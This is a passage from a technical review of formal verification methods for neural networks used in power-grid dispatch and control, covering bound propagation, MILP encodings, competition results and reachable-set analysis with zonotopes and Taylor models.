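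The other option is to split on a ReLU, with one case for a positive input and one for a negative input. The method beta-CROWN does this within bound propagation. In the case $2x-1 \ge 0$, for instance, it can add a term to the ceiling:

$$g(x) \le (\text{linear bound}) + \beta\,(2x-1), \qquad \beta \ge 0.$$

The added term can't be negative in this case, so the ceiling remains valid. The tool then adjusts $\beta$ together with the slopes to make the ceiling as low as possible. In the example, it only has to split on the first ReLU. With $\beta = 0$, the ceiling is 85 in both cases if the second ReLU's slope is 1 in the positive case and 0 in the negative case.

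### Complete and incomplete verifiers

Given enough time, a complete verifier always returns either a proof or a counterexample. Solving the MILP is complete, and so is bound propagation with enough splits on the ReLUs. A single pass of interval bounds or CROWN is incomplete because it works with a set of outputs larger than the set the network can actually produce, so it may fail to prove a true claim. Proofs from both kinds of verifier are equally valid if the software is correct.

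Incomplete verifiers can greatly understate how much input change a network tolerates. On small image classifiers, Tjeng and colleagues compared the smallest input change that alters the network's answer with the largest change that such verifiers could prove would leave the answer unchanged. When every input could change at once, the proven size was less than half the true one. A developer with only an incomplete verifier may therefore have to claim a much smaller envelope than the true one.

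### Why the cost grows

Each undecided ReLU doubles the number of possible cases, so $k$ of them give $2^k$. Timings by Tjeng and colleagues on classifiers of handwritten digits clearly show that the total number of ReLUs matters much less, although the computers were modest and the software is now old.

| Network | ReLUs | Undecided, on average | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, trained to have tight bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
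| Same design, trained on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Large, trained to have tight bounds | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| One hidden layer, trained with another kind of bound | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The solver took almost seven times as long on the network with 500 ReLUs as on the one with 48,064, partly because it could not rule out any of the 500-ReLU network's possible answers in advance. The solver can rule out an answer if its highest possible score is below another answer's lowest possible score. The same check could rule out many of a topology policy's actions.

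Tight bounds also let the solver discard cases early. For the first network in the table, 121 undecided ReLUs allow $2^{121}$ combinations, but the solver examined an average of only about two cases per image. When the researchers calculated the bounds over all images instead of only those close to the one being tested, the solver examined about 650 cases and the mean time rose to 58 seconds. Using one constant $M$ in place of separate $l$ and $u$ raised the time more than a thousandfold.

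A wider envelope makes both problems worse because it widens the range that enters each ReLU. More ReLUs are then undecided, and the relaxation of those that were already undecided becomes looser. The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at $a = 0$, where the distance is $-ul/(u-l)$. This distance is 0.5 for a range of $-1$ to 1, and 1 for a range of $-2$ to 2. In the example, an envelope of 0.6 to 1 leaves no ReLU undecided, and linear bounds prove the limit without splitting.

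The developer can divide an envelope into regions and prove the bound for each one, as long as the regions together cover the whole envelope. Training can also make a network easier to verify. Tjeng and colleagues suggest rewarding a network during training for having ReLUs that stay on or stay off, and they found that setting many weights to zero made verification easier.

### What a current tool does

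The tutorial by Li and colleagues covers alpha-beta-CROWN, the tool that came first in the 2026 verification competition. The user writes the policy, and anything else in the claim, as one function built from standard operations. These include products and sines as well as ReLUs, so the function can contain a model of the system as well as the network. The tool then works in stages:

1. It searches for a counterexample by starting from many inputs and moving each one in the direction that brings it closer to a violation. If it finds one, it stops and returns "falsified".
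2. It runs bound propagation once, without splitting. If the bound is good enough, it returns "verified".
3. It splits the envelope and bounds the pieces, tens of thousands at a time on a graphics processor. It also searches each piece for counterexamples.
4. If time runs out first, it returns "unknown".

If the verifier reaches its time limit, 360 seconds by default, the result is "unknown", which an operator should not count as a pass. A developer who tests a claim at 1,000 grid states and reports "no violations found" may have 600 proofs and 400 timeouts. The developer should report the two numbers separately. More time, smaller regions or a retrained network may settle some of the unknown cases.

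The tool accepts only box-shaped envelopes, which set a separate range for each input. An operator who also wants to limit total load has to write the claim as "either total load is above the limit or the command is within its bounds." The tool proves such a claim by showing that at least one part holds throughout each piece of the box. The same method suits the earlier claim that a policy never recommends opening line 7. The tool needs to show only that, on each piece, some other action always scores higher than opening the line, and that action can differ between pieces.

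The bounds can also guide training, because the tool can calculate how they change with the network's weights. Li and colleagues report that for a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor drone, training on the bounds produced a controller that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

### Rounding errors and verifier bugs

Many proof methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, and the verifier and the control room's computer may round differently. A proved upper bound of 99.99999 MW is therefore weak evidence that the output stays within a 100 MW limit, while the 85 MW bound in the example leaves an ample margin. In a topology policy, rounding could change the chosen action if two scores are almost equal. The requirement should include a margin much larger than any plausible rounding error.

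Rounding can also produce false counterexamples. MILP solvers typically accept a value such as 0.00001 for the binary variable $b$ as zero. If $u$ is 10,000, the constraint $z \le u\,b$ then lets a ReLU that should be off output as much as 0.1. Running the reported input through the real network shows whether the counterexample is real.

The competition's organizers do this for every counterexample, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Earlier rules let a counterexample break the stated constraints slightly, so one tool could be credited with proving a claim and another with refuting it. Inputs must now meet the constraints exactly. If the network's output misses its constraint by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample gets its points, but the organizers don't use the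 result to declare another tool's proof wrong.

A false proof is harder to detect because no single input can confirm a proof. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a correct one. Errors can also enter through the file that specifies the claim. Ladner and colleagues report that the old file format had no precise grammar and that each tool read it with its own program, and these programs differed slightly in what they accepted. A new version released in 2026 has a formal grammar.

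A developer can test a verifier with little computation by running the network on many random inputs and comparing the outputs with the verifier's bounds. Any output outside the bounds reveals a bug. Ladner and colleagues describe a tool, ACT, with this check built in. A developer can also give the verifier a network built to violate the property being checked, to see whether it returns a false proof, and repeat important proofs with a second tool that shares no code with the first.

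## Adding the power-flow equations: what has been proved, and at what size

A proof that a neural network never commands more than 100 MW does not show whether a line will overload, because that depends on the grid. The verifier therefore needs a model of the grid as well as the neural network. Most published proofs that include both concern neural networks that imitate optimal power flow, the calculation that finds the cheapest generator outputs that meet demand within the grid's limits. Such a neural network reads the load at every bus and returns a set of generator outputs, called a dispatch.

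### From generator outputs to line flows

Under DC power flow, each line flow is a weighted sum of the power injected at the buses:

$$f = H\,(p - d).$$

Here $p$ is the generation at each bus, $d$ is the load, and $H$ holds the weights, which engineers call power transfer distribution factors. One generator, at the "slack" bus, makes up the difference between the total load and the generation the neural network dispatches at the other buses. These relations are all linear, so adding them to the encoding of a ReLU network still gives a MILP.

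In an invented example, three identical lines join three buses in a triangle. The slack generator is at bus 1, the network sets a generator's output $g$ at bus 2, and a load $d$ of 60 to 100 MW is at bus 3. If bus 1 supplied everything, two thirds of the power would take the direct line to bus 3 and one third would go through bus 2. Each megawatt from bus 2 instead takes a third of a megawatt off the direct line, which therefore carries

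$$f_{13} = \frac{2d - g}{3}.$$

Suppose the network computes $g = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(d-60)$, so its output lies between 0 and 80 MW. The line's limit is 50 MW. Combining the highest load with the lowest output gives an upper bound of 67 MW on the flow, which is above the limit, so the check is inconclusive. But the output is zero only when the load is 60 MW. Substituting the network's formula for $g$ gives a flow of $(2d - 2d + 120)/3 = 40$ MW at every load, so the limit holds. A bound on the output alone ignores how the output depends on the load, so the verifier has to analyze the network and the grid together.

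The result covers only the grid with all three lines in service. If the line between buses 2 and 3 fails, the direct line has to carry the whole load, up to 100 MW. An N-1 claim therefore needs a separate matrix $H$ for each contingency.

### What changes with AC power flow

The AC power-flow equations multiply voltages together. If a vector $v$ holds the real and imaginary parts of every bus voltage, then each power injection, squared current and squared voltage magnitude has the form $v^{T} M v$ for some matrix $M$. With the binary variables for the ReLUs, the problem becomes a mixed-integer quadratic program. Writing the voltages as magnitudes and angles gives sines and cosines instead.

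Besides determining which ReLUs are on, a solver for such a problem has to split the voltage ranges, because the usual linear bounds on a product of two unknowns stay loose until both ranges are narrow.

A dispatch doesn't directly give the voltages, which come from solving the AC power-flow equations. The verifier can treat every voltage as an unknown that must satisfy those equations. Alternatively, the neural network can predict the voltages, which makes the flows easy to calculate. However, the injections calculated from predicted voltages may not match the actual loads, so this mismatch needs its own limit.

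### Security classifiers

The earliest proofs avoided the AC equations. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis trained networks to label operating points "safe" or "unsafe" and verified the labels. On a 9-bus grid, a point counted as safe if it met all DC limits after any of six line outages. The network had four inputs, each scaled to between 0 and 1, and three layers of 50 ReLUs.

A MILP solver proved that, for a network with 80 percent of its weights set to zero, all four inputs could rise from zero to 32.7 percent of their range before the network stopped labeling them "safe". The proof took about 2 seconds, compared with almost 8 minutes for the same design with all its weights. But heavy sampling had found a truly unsafe point at 31.7 percent, so the network mislabels at least one unsafe point, even though the proof about its output was correct.

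The 162-bus version had 17 inputs, 400 ReLUs and 24 line outages. The researchers asked how far the inputs had to rise from zero before the network classified any point as safe. The solver found the answer for a sparse network, 65.2 percent, in 22 seconds, but had not found one for a dense network after 50 minutes. The nearest point that was actually safe was at 66.2 percent, so the sparse network also put the start of the safe region slightly too low.

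Two other classifiers used AC power flow only to label the training data. The MILP contained no AC equations, so it stayed solvable but couldn't bound a flow or a voltage.

- **14 buses:** The labels combined N-1 security with small-signal stability, the grid's ability to settle after a small disturbance. Test accuracy was 99.8 percent, but a network that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 99.0 percent. The trained network recognised 12 of the 15 safe test points. At one safe point, a change of 0.5 percent in the inputs produced a false "unsafe".
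- **162 buses, with uncertain wind and load:** Test accuracy was 90.5 percent, and the network called 609 of 13,944 unsafe points safe. Allowing the inputs to change by 1 percent exposed wrong labels near another 31.6 percent of the test points.

Control rooms have used other kinds of security classifiers for years, but a proof about a classifier's label is of limited use to an operator who needs to know how large an overload is.

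### Worst-case overloads under DC power flow

Venzke and colleagues added the line flows to the MILP in 2020. Their networks had three layers of 50 ReLUs and predicted the lowest-cost DC dispatch, with each load varying between 60 and 100 percent of its maximum. The table compares the worst overload among 100,000 sampled load combinations with the worst across the full range of loads. All figures are averages over five trained networks.

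| Buses | Maximum total load (MW) | Worst line overload in samples (MW) | Worst line overload from MILP (MW) | Worst generator violation from MILP (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 315 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 30 | 283 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| 39 | 6,254 | 37 | 120 | 271 |
| 57 | 1,251 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| 118 | 4,242 | 16 | 511 | 998 |
| 162 | 7,239 | 180 | 974 | 1,563 |
| 300 | 23,526 | 693 | 3,449 | 3,659 |

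On the 118-bus grid, the worst overload was 33 times larger than any in the samples. An ordinary accuracy score would not have revealed this, because the average error in the predicted dispatch was below 1 percent of the generators' ranges on every grid. Only the 57-bus grid had no possible line overload, and its generators could still exceed their limits.

Tightening the ReLU bounds took 3.4 minutes on average on a laptop, and solving the MILPs took another 1.4 minutes. The calculations were this fast partly because the shortcut described earlier fixed 56 percent of the ReLUs on or off, so these figures are only as reliable as that shortcut.

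The slack generator was often the weak point. It has to absorb the sum of the errors in all the other outputs, and it had the worst generator violation in 18 of the 35 networks. In 24 of the 35, the worst line overload was on a line connected to the slack bus. A developer could leave more margin on that generator and its lines.

The worst loadings were also at the edges of the load range. For the 39-, 57- and 118-bus grids, the researchers cut 8 percentage points off each end of that range without retraining the networks, and every worst case fell below 20 percent of its original value. Training on a wider range than the one claimed is therefore a simple remedy, provided that a monitor detects when loads leave the claimed range during operation.

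Proving how far a dispatch's cost could exceed the optimum was harder, because the MILP also had to describe the optimal dispatch. The solver needed 26 minutes for the 118-bus grid and didn't finish within 3 hours for the 162-bus or 300-bus grid.

### First attempts with AC power flow

Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis tried to find the worst line overload for an AC dispatch network on a 39-bus grid. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis, 2022) quotes a passage reporting that the solver did not close the gap between its bounds within 5 hours. Under DC power flow, a grid of the same size had taken minutes.

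Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis then developed a method called Sequential Targeted Tightening, which looks for a good ceiling instead of the exact answer. It replaces each product of unknowns with a new variable and adds constraints that tie the variable to the product. For a voltage $v$ between 0.9 and 1.1 of nominal, let $X$ stand for $v^2$. A condition from semidefinite programming, a type of optimization that solvers handle well, requires $X \ge v^2$. The range supplies another constraint, since both $1.1-v$ and $v-0.9$ are at least zero and so is their product:

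$$(1.1 - v)(v - 0.9) \ge 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad X \le 2v - 0.99.$$

At $v = 1$, these two conditions confine $X$ to between 1.00 and 1.01.

Multiplying every pair of constraints in this way would give 158,404 new ones for a 14-bus grid, too many for the solver. The method therefore solves a loose version first, finds the constraints that its answer breaks most badly, adds those, and solves again. In one 14-bus run, adding 32 constraints over four rounds made about 2,500 others hold as well. The ceiling is valid after every round and never rises, so an engineer can stop once it is low enough.

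The tests used networks with 25 to 100 ReLUs and let loads vary by up to 50 percent in either direction. Gurobi, a commercial solver, had the same amount of time to solve the original problem.

| Buses | Mean time for ten rounds | Gurobi's ceiling divided by the new ceiling, mean for real power | Same ratio for reactive power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 12 s | 10.1 | 8.5 |
| 57 | 4.6 to 5.4 min | 3.7 | 2.1 |
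| 118 | 13 to 14 min | 2.2 | 0.91 |
| 200 | 38 to 43 min | 949 | 273 |

A ratio above 1 favours the new method. The ratios at 200 buses are probably so high because Gurobi had made little progress by then. The researchers chose not to assess the ceilings, so the ratios don't show whether any of these networks was accurate enough to use. The solver had numerical trouble in several tests.

More importantly, each network took the bus voltages as input and estimated the resulting injections and currents, rather than choosing a dispatch. The ceiling applied to the error in that estimate. The researchers explain how to extend the method to a dispatch network, but they did not test one.

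### Faster tools and larger grids

Running bound propagation on graphics processors made verification much faster for DC problems. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis, 2023) applied alpha-beta-CROWN to a neural network with 1,000 ReLUs that dispatches generators on a 300-bus system. Each load could vary by 25 percent either way, and the claim covered all 68 generator limits at once.

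To combine the limits, they added layers that calculate the smallest remaining margin. This works because a ReLU can compute a minimum exactly:

$$\min(a, b) = a - \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b).$$

Repeating the step in pairs reduces 68 margins to one number, and the limits hold if that number is never negative.

At the grid's actual generator limits, the tool found a violation in under 6 seconds, and it found others when the researchers raised the limits by 10 percent. It proved that no violation exists only when they raised the limits by 20 percent, and that proof took 18 seconds. Gurobi had not finished after an hour, although it ran on an ordinary processor. The paper is good evidence that the tool is fast, but the neural network it checked failed at the grid's actual limits.

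The 300-bus claim did not cover line flows. Chevalier and colleagues tested N-1 flow limits only on a grid with four buses and four lines, using a network of four ReLUs. At the time, the tool could not include the power-balance equations as constraints, so they developed a method for adding them and tested it separately. Without splitting into cases, the method proved the limits at two of the six line ratings tried, while an exact MILP proved them at all six.

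Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies*, returned to exact answers, for grids of up to 1,354 buses. Their dispatch networks end with repair layers that force each generator into its range and adjust total generation to match demand, so both constraints always hold. Lines can still be overloaded, but each overload adds a penalty to the cost. The paper bounds how far the cost of the network's dispatch, including penalties, can exceed the lowest possible cost.

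Earlier formulations included the conditions for the cheapest dispatch, which made the 2020 cost calculations so slow. Chen and colleagues showed that these conditions are unnecessary. The solver can compare the network's dispatch with any permitted dispatch, because maximizing the cost difference already moves it towards the cheapest one. Removing the conditions cut the average number of binary variables for the 300-bus grid from 861 to 325.

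The envelope let total load rise or fall by a set percentage and each load vary by a further 5 percentage points. All cases on the 57- and 118-bus grids were solved within about a minute. On the 300-bus grid, the solution time depended heavily on the envelope.

| Range of total load, 300 buses | Time | Largest cost difference found | Proved ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0% | 63 s | $546,000 | Same |
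| ±1% | 166 s | $564,000 | Same |
| ±2% | 7 min | $572,000 | Same |
| ±5% | 2.9 h | $651,000 | Same |
| ±10% | Stopped at 6 h | $597,000 | $3.8 million |
| ±20% | Stopped at 6 h | $583,000 | $9.3 million |

The last two rows show that the worst case a solver finds can understate the true one. The ±10 percent envelope includes everything in the ±5 percent one, so its true worst case must be at least $651,000, but in six hours the solver had found nothing worse than $597,000. If the smaller problem had not been solved, the search result alone would not have revealed the shortfall.

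The solver did not close the gap between its upper and lower bounds in any of the 1,354-bus cases. With total load fixed, the upper bound was $26 million, and at ±20 percent it was $236 million, while the largest differences found were below $0.6 million. These upper bounds are valid but too loose to be of much use to an operator. A regional transmission grid can have thousands of buses, so exact verification of this kind has not yet reached the grid sizes where a dispatch network would save the most time.

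### Checking each dispatch instead

One response to this barrier has been to check each dispatch as it is produced instead of proving a guarantee in advance. In *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025) train a second network alongside the dispatch network to produce a lower bound on the cost of any permitted dispatch. If the proposed dispatch costs $101,000 and the bound is $100,000, the dispatch is at most 1 percent above the optimum, and this can be established without solving the problem. When the difference exceeds a chosen tolerance, an ordinary solver computes the dispatch instead.

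On a 9,241-bus model of the European grid, this combination was up to 925 times faster than a conventional solver with a tolerance of 1 percent. Klamkin and colleagues argue that proofs over a whole operating envelope are computationally demanding and too pessimistic, because neural networks with average cost gaps under 1 percent can have worst-case gaps above 100 percent.

That argument is fair for cost, where a rare bad answer wastes some money and the solver can catch it. It is weaker for overloads because line limits are again penalties here. A dispatch with a small overload could pass the cost check, so the flows would need their own check. The method also needs time for the solver to run, so it suits advice every five minutes much better than emergency control.

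### Recent work on AC networks

Verification tools have become better suited to AC power flow because alpha-beta-CROWN now accepts functions that contain products and sines. The annual verification competition includes a benchmark, ml4acopf, with networks that approximate AC optimal power flow.

Each competition instance is a claim that is either true or false over a stated set of inputs, so the number of instances a tool decides measures the tool's capability. That number doesn't give the worst violation in megawatts or volts, and it is no guide to a network outside the benchmark. To get an upper bound on the worst violation, a developer has to repeat the proof with different thresholds, as Giraud and colleagues did in 2025.

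Those researchers also penalised the proved ceiling on the worst case during training. A lower ceiling afterwards does not prove that the true worst case fell, because the network may only have become easier to bound. The lower ceiling is still useful, since an operator can rely only on what has been proved.

### What carries over to a learned policy

Most of these networks predict one dispatch for one fixed topology. A policy that adjusts generator outputs under a fixed topology is similar enough that the DC methods apply at each step. The developer would have to add a limit on how fast generators can change their output, because the dispatch problems described here limit only generator output and line flows.

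For a topology policy, the matrix $H$ changes with the action. Let $H^{k,c}$ be the matrix after action $k$ and contingency $c$, and $\bar f$ the emergency ratings. The claim for one step is then

$$y_k(x) = \max_j\, y_j(x) \;\Rightarrow\; \big|H^{k,c}(p-d)\big| \le \bar f \qquad \text{for all } k,\ c \text{ and } x \in X.$$

Whenever the network would choose an action, the flows after that action must stay within limits under every contingency. Each pair of action and contingency is the kind of problem that current tools can handle, since they need to show only that another action scores higher or that the flows are within limits. The obstacle is the number of pairs. A grid with 20 lines and 200 actions needs 4,200 matrices for a single starting topology, one for each pair, counting the case with no contingency.

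A developer can do some of this work by hand. In the earlier five-line example, one strong line was out and the policy opened the weak line. If another strong line then fails, two remain, with emergency ratings that add up to 640 MW. Opening the weak line without redispatch is therefore N-1 secure only if the transfer is 640 MW or less. The developer then only has to prove that the policy network never gives this action the highest score when the transfer exceeds 640 MW, which requires no grid model.

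A dispatch network reads only loads, which can vary independently, but a policy usually reads line flows and generator outputs too, and these depend on one another. If the envelope gives each measurement its own range, it will include many combinations that can't occur, and the proof may fail on one of them. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis saw this effect on their 162-bus classifier, where requiring generation to match load moved the answer from 59.4 to 65.2 percent, close to the true 66.2. For a policy, it is better to calculate the flows from the loads and generation inside the model, and then add the measurement errors.

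Assurance about repeated actions doesn't carry over from dispatch networks to control policies. If a dispatch network reads only the loads, a bound for one dispatch holds every time it runs, as long as the loads stay in the envelope and the topology doesn't change. A policy, however, changes the topology and generator outputs that it will read five minutes later. It might open one line and then another and end in a topology that no proof covered, even if each action was proved secure from the state its proof considered. The one-step result extends to the next step only if the proof covers every state the policy can produce as a starting state.

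## Following the closed loop over time with reachable sets

Reachability analysis extends a one-step proof over many steps. The analyst starts with a set of states, such as all those with frequency within 0.1 Hz of nominal, and calculates a set that contains every state the grid can reach in one step under the policy. That set is the starting point for the next step, and so on to the end of the horizon. If none of these sets contains a state that breaks a limit, the limit holds for every starting state and every disturbance in the operating envelope, under the stated model.

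The reachable set of a closed loop is the set of states it can enter. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) point out in *POLAR-Express* that no algorithm can decide exactly which states are reachable for nonlinear systems in general. Tools therefore compute an enclosure, a simpler set guaranteed to contain the reachable set. As with bounds on a network's output, an enclosure that stays within the limits proves that the closed loop does too, but one that crosses a limit is inconclusive.

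### A frequency example

In an invented example, $x$ is the frequency deviation in hertz, and a learned policy sets a correction $u$ once a second:

$$x' = x + 0.5u + w.$$

Here $x'$ is the deviation one second later, and $w$ is a disturbance of at most 0.02 in either direction. The policy is meant to command $u = -x$. The developer has used bound propagation to prove that the network's output stays within 0.02 of $-x$ for deviations up to 0.5 Hz. The frequency starts within 0.1 Hz of nominal, and the limit on the deviation is 0.2 Hz.

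The simplest method takes the range of $u$ from the network verifier and passes it to the grid model. If $x$ lies within $r$ of zero, $u$ lies within $r + 0.02$, so the next radius is

$$r' = r + 0.5(r + 0.02) + 0.02 = 1.5r + 0.03.$$

The radius passes the limit at the second step, so the proof fails, but this is a false alarm. The calculation reaches 0.18 in the first step by combining $x = 0.1$ with $u = 0.12$, which pushes the frequency up when it is already high. At $x = 0.1$, the policy actually commands a value between $-0.12$ and $-0.08$.

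The remedy is to keep the link between state and action. Writing $u = -x + e$, where $e$ is the network's error, gives

$$x' = 0.5x + 0.5e + w, \qquad r' = 0.5r + 0.03.$$

| Step | Radius with $u$ independent of $x$ (Hz) | Radius with the dependence kept (Hz) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.065 |

The radius in the last column tends to 0.06, and the limit holds indefinitely, not just for three steps. This is because the enclosure after one step lies inside the starting set, so the next step begins from states that the proof already covers.

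The do-nothing policy fails the same test. With $u = 0$, the radius grows by 0.02 Hz every second and reaches 0.22 Hz after six seconds. This violation can actually occur, because the disturbance can stay at 0.02 the whole time.

Wang and colleagues report that early tools for neural controllers had the problem in the middle column. These tools bounded the network's output with intervals, passed the result to a separate tool for the physical system, and produced enclosures that were far too large.

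### Intervals, zonotopes and Taylor models

An interval is enough to enclose one state variable. With several, the simplest enclosure is a box that gives each variable its own range, but boxes grow quickly when the variables oscillate. *Review on Set-Theoretic Methods for Safety Verification and Control of Power System* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses a model of one generator connected to a large grid. With its coefficients, the rotor's angle and speed together trace a circle about once a second. In an eighth of a second, a square box of states therefore turns by about 45 degrees, and the smallest upright box around it is 1.41 times as wide. Enclosing the states in a new upright box at each step makes the box 32 times its original width after ten steps, although the states themselves have not spread.

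A zonotope can turn with the states. It consists of a centre $c$ and a list of vectors $g_i$, each of which can contribute any amount between $-1$ and 1 times itself:

$$Z = \Big\{\, c + \sum_i \alpha_i g_i \;:\; -1 \le \alpha_i \le 1 \Big\}.$$

The literature calls these vectors "generators", which is confusing in a power system. In the frequency example, the start is $x = 0.1\alpha_1$, the command is $u = -0.1\alpha_1 + 0.02\alpha_2$ and the disturbance is $0.02\alpha_3$. One step gives

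$$x' = 0.05\alpha_1 + 0.01\alpha_2 + 0.02\alpha_3.$$

The shared symbol $\alpha_1$ preserves the dependence between state and action. Adding the sizes of the terms gives 0.08, as before. Checking a limit is just as easy with many states, because the largest value of a quantity $y^T x$ in the zonotope, such as one generator's frequency, is $y^T c + \sum_i |y^T g_i|$.

Every step adds new vectors, here two per second, so a tool has to merge the small ones occasionally. Merging keeps the enclosure valid but makes it somewhat larger.

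A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval for whatever the polynomial misses. After two steps of the example, it is

$$x_2 \in 0.25\,x_0 + [-0.045,\ 0.045].$$

This again gives a radius of 0.07, but it also expresses the result as a function of the starting state $x_0$. For nonlinear systems, the polynomial can include squares and products, so it can follow a curved set that a zonotope would overestimate. Wang and colleagues find that this kind of enclosure handles large starting sets and long horizons better. However, it requires more computation, because a polynomial in many variables has many terms.

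### Generators and network together

The frequency example left out the network. A realistic model needs differential equations for quantities that take time to change, such as rotor speeds and the internal states of voltage regulators and governors. It also needs algebraic equations for the network, whose voltages adjust almost at once. Together they form a differential-algebraic system:

$$\dot{x}_d = f(x_d, x_a, u, w), \qquad 0 = g(x_d, x_a, u, w).$$

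The vector $x_d$ holds the slow quantities, and $x_a$ holds the bus voltages and angles. Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026), in *Power System CBFs*, stress that many studies of learned frequency and stability controllers eliminate $x_a$ to get a simpler model. A proof on such a model can cover frequency but not bus voltages, because the model no longer includes them.

To take one step, a zonotope tool linearizes both sets of equations around the centre of the current set. The network equations then give the change in $x_a$ for any change in $x_d$, so the tool can substitute them out without losing the voltages. With subscripts for derivatives, the remaining system has the matrix $A = f_d - f_a\, g_a^{-1} g_d$, and the next set is

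$$R_{k+1} = e^{A\Delta} R_k \,\oplus\, D \,\oplus\, E.$$

The sign $\oplus$ means adding every member of one set to every member of the other. $D$ is the spread that inputs and disturbances cause during a step of length $\Delta$, and $E$ bounds the error of the linearization. Without $E$, the proof would apply only to the linearized grid. Tools also enclose the path between the start and end of each step, because a voltage can dip and recover in that time.

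This scheme can handle a learned policy if the developer can write it as $u = Kx_d + e$ with a proved bound on $e$, as in the frequency example. If $B$ describes how the command affects the states, the closed loop has the matrix $A + BK$, and $e$ is treated as another disturbance. The bound on $e$ has to hold over the whole enclosure at every step. A policy that is far from linear would need a large $e$, a split enclosure or a Taylor model.

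### Grids with conventional controllers

Althoff's *Formal and Compositional Analysis of Power Systems Using Reachable Sets* (2014) is the usual reference for grids of moderate size. According to Albustami and colleagues, it verified transient stability (the ability of generators to stay synchronized after a large disturbance), variable renewable production and voltage bounds on the IEEE 30-bus test grid without simplifying the model. The method linearizes the full model once, then computes the linearization errors part by part. The controllers were not learned, and Albustami and colleagues describe this line of work as covering only grids with no controller or a passive one.

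*Neuro-Reachability of Networked Microgrids* (Zhou and Zhang, 2021) uses a neural network to model part of the grid, while the controllers are conventional. The test system has four connected microgrids, small local grids with their own power sources. Zhou and Zhang assumed that one microgrid's equations were unknown and trained the network on recorded fluctuations to supply them. Each source's output was uncertain by 20 percent, and some tests added a brief short circuit. The resulting reachable sets enclosed those from the physical model and were only slightly larger. The sets were narrower and settled sooner when the sources had secondary control, which restores frequency and voltage after a disturbance, than when they had simple droop control. The paper reports no computing times.

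Zhou and Zhang add a term for the learned grid model's error. They choose the smallest error range for which the enclosure contains every recorded trajectory. This calibration is sensible, but it uses a finite set of recordings. If a fault causes a larger model error than any in the recordings, the real state can leave the enclosure, so the result is not a proof about the real microgrids.

The study by Albustami and colleagues comes closest to the closed loop of a deployed policy, because it includes a safety filter. The filter uses a control barrier function $h$, which is positive inside the limits and negative outside. Every 20 milliseconds, it solves a small optimization problem to find the command that keeps $h$ from falling below zero while staying as close as possible to the proposed command. If no permitted command can do this, the filter allows a violation but keeps it small. The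 framework allows a learned policy to propose the commands, but the case studies use ordinary voltage regulators and governors, so nothing in this loop was learned either.

The zonotope calculations covered two standard test grids. The Kundur system has four generators in two areas, and the IEEE 39-bus system has ten generators and more than 170 algebraic variables. Load could differ from a planned ramp by about 1 percent of its nominal value. Voltage had to stay between 0.95 and 1.05 times its nominal value, and frequency had to stay within 0.5 Hz of nominal.

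| Grid and quantity | Event | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kundur, four voltages | Load rises 2% in 0.4 s | 1.5 s | Certified, with a margin of 0.013 of nominal |
| 39 buses, ten frequencies | Load rises 2% in 0.8 s | 2.5 s | Certified, with a margin of 0.4 Hz |
| Kundur, four frequencies | One generator trips | 1.5 s | Not certified; leaves the band in simulation |
| 39 buses, seven voltages | Load rises 15% in 1 s | 2.5 s | Not certified; leaves the band in simulation |
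| 39 buses, seven voltages | Load rises 20% in 2 s | 3.8 s | Not certified; leaves the band in simulation |

Computing the 39-bus certificate took about 8 minutes, or roughly 4 seconds for each of the 125 steps. As a check, the researchers simulated 50 random trajectories for each certified case, and all of them stayed inside the enclosure.

In each of the last three rows, an ordinary simulation with the filter running breaks the limit, so no correct method could certify these cases. The filter still helped. In the 15 percent ramp, it reduced the worst voltage violation by a factor of about 5.6. In the 20 percent ramp, the voltage collapsed after 2.6 seconds without the filter, but the filtered simulation ran to the end. An operator might highly value avoiding that collapse, though the evidence is a single simulated trajectory.

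Both certified cases are mild. Neither includes a contingency, and a 2 percent change in load is well below what an N-1 requirement has to cover. On a 140-bus system, the preparatory algebra involved about 600 algebraic variables and did not finish in a practical time, so the calculation never reached the stage of computing a reachable set.

Albustami and colleagues first defined the disturbance set by bounding how fast the load and its rates of change could vary. Each bound looked reasonable on its own, but together they allowed the load to grow to about 4,000 times its nominal value in 1.5 seconds, so the researchers switched to the 1 percent band around a planned ramp. A reviewer can catch this mistake by asking for the most extreme disturbance that the stated bounds permit.

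How the calculation represents the filter matters even more for a learned policy. The calculation has two modes. One assumes that the filter never intervenes, and the other lets the filter's command take any permitted value at any moment, regardless of the grid's state. The paper does not state which mode produced each certificate, but neither keeps the dependence between state and action. The second mode corresponds to the middle column of the frequency example and does not account for the filter pushing in the right direction.

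In that mode, if the limits hold for every command in the range, they also hold for any policy whose output a limiter confines to that range, so retraining the network would not invalidate the proof. A developer could try this first, since it requires no analysis of the network. It will only work where the policy has too little authority to cause harm, and such a policy probably has little authority to help either.

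### The size of learned controllers that tools can handle

Tools for closed loops with neural controllers come mostly from robotics, vehicles and aircraft. Wang and colleagues compared their tool, POLAR-Express, with six others on benchmarks of up to 12 states. Five of the others, including one that combines alpha-beta-CROWN with a separate tool for the physical system, mainly pass ranges or shapes between the controller and the system. POLAR-Express and Verisig 2.0 pass Taylor models through the network layer by layer, so the command remains a function of the starting state. In Wang and colleagues' own evaluation, POLAR-Express was the fastest and gave the tightest enclosures, which is consistent with the arithmetic of the frequency example.

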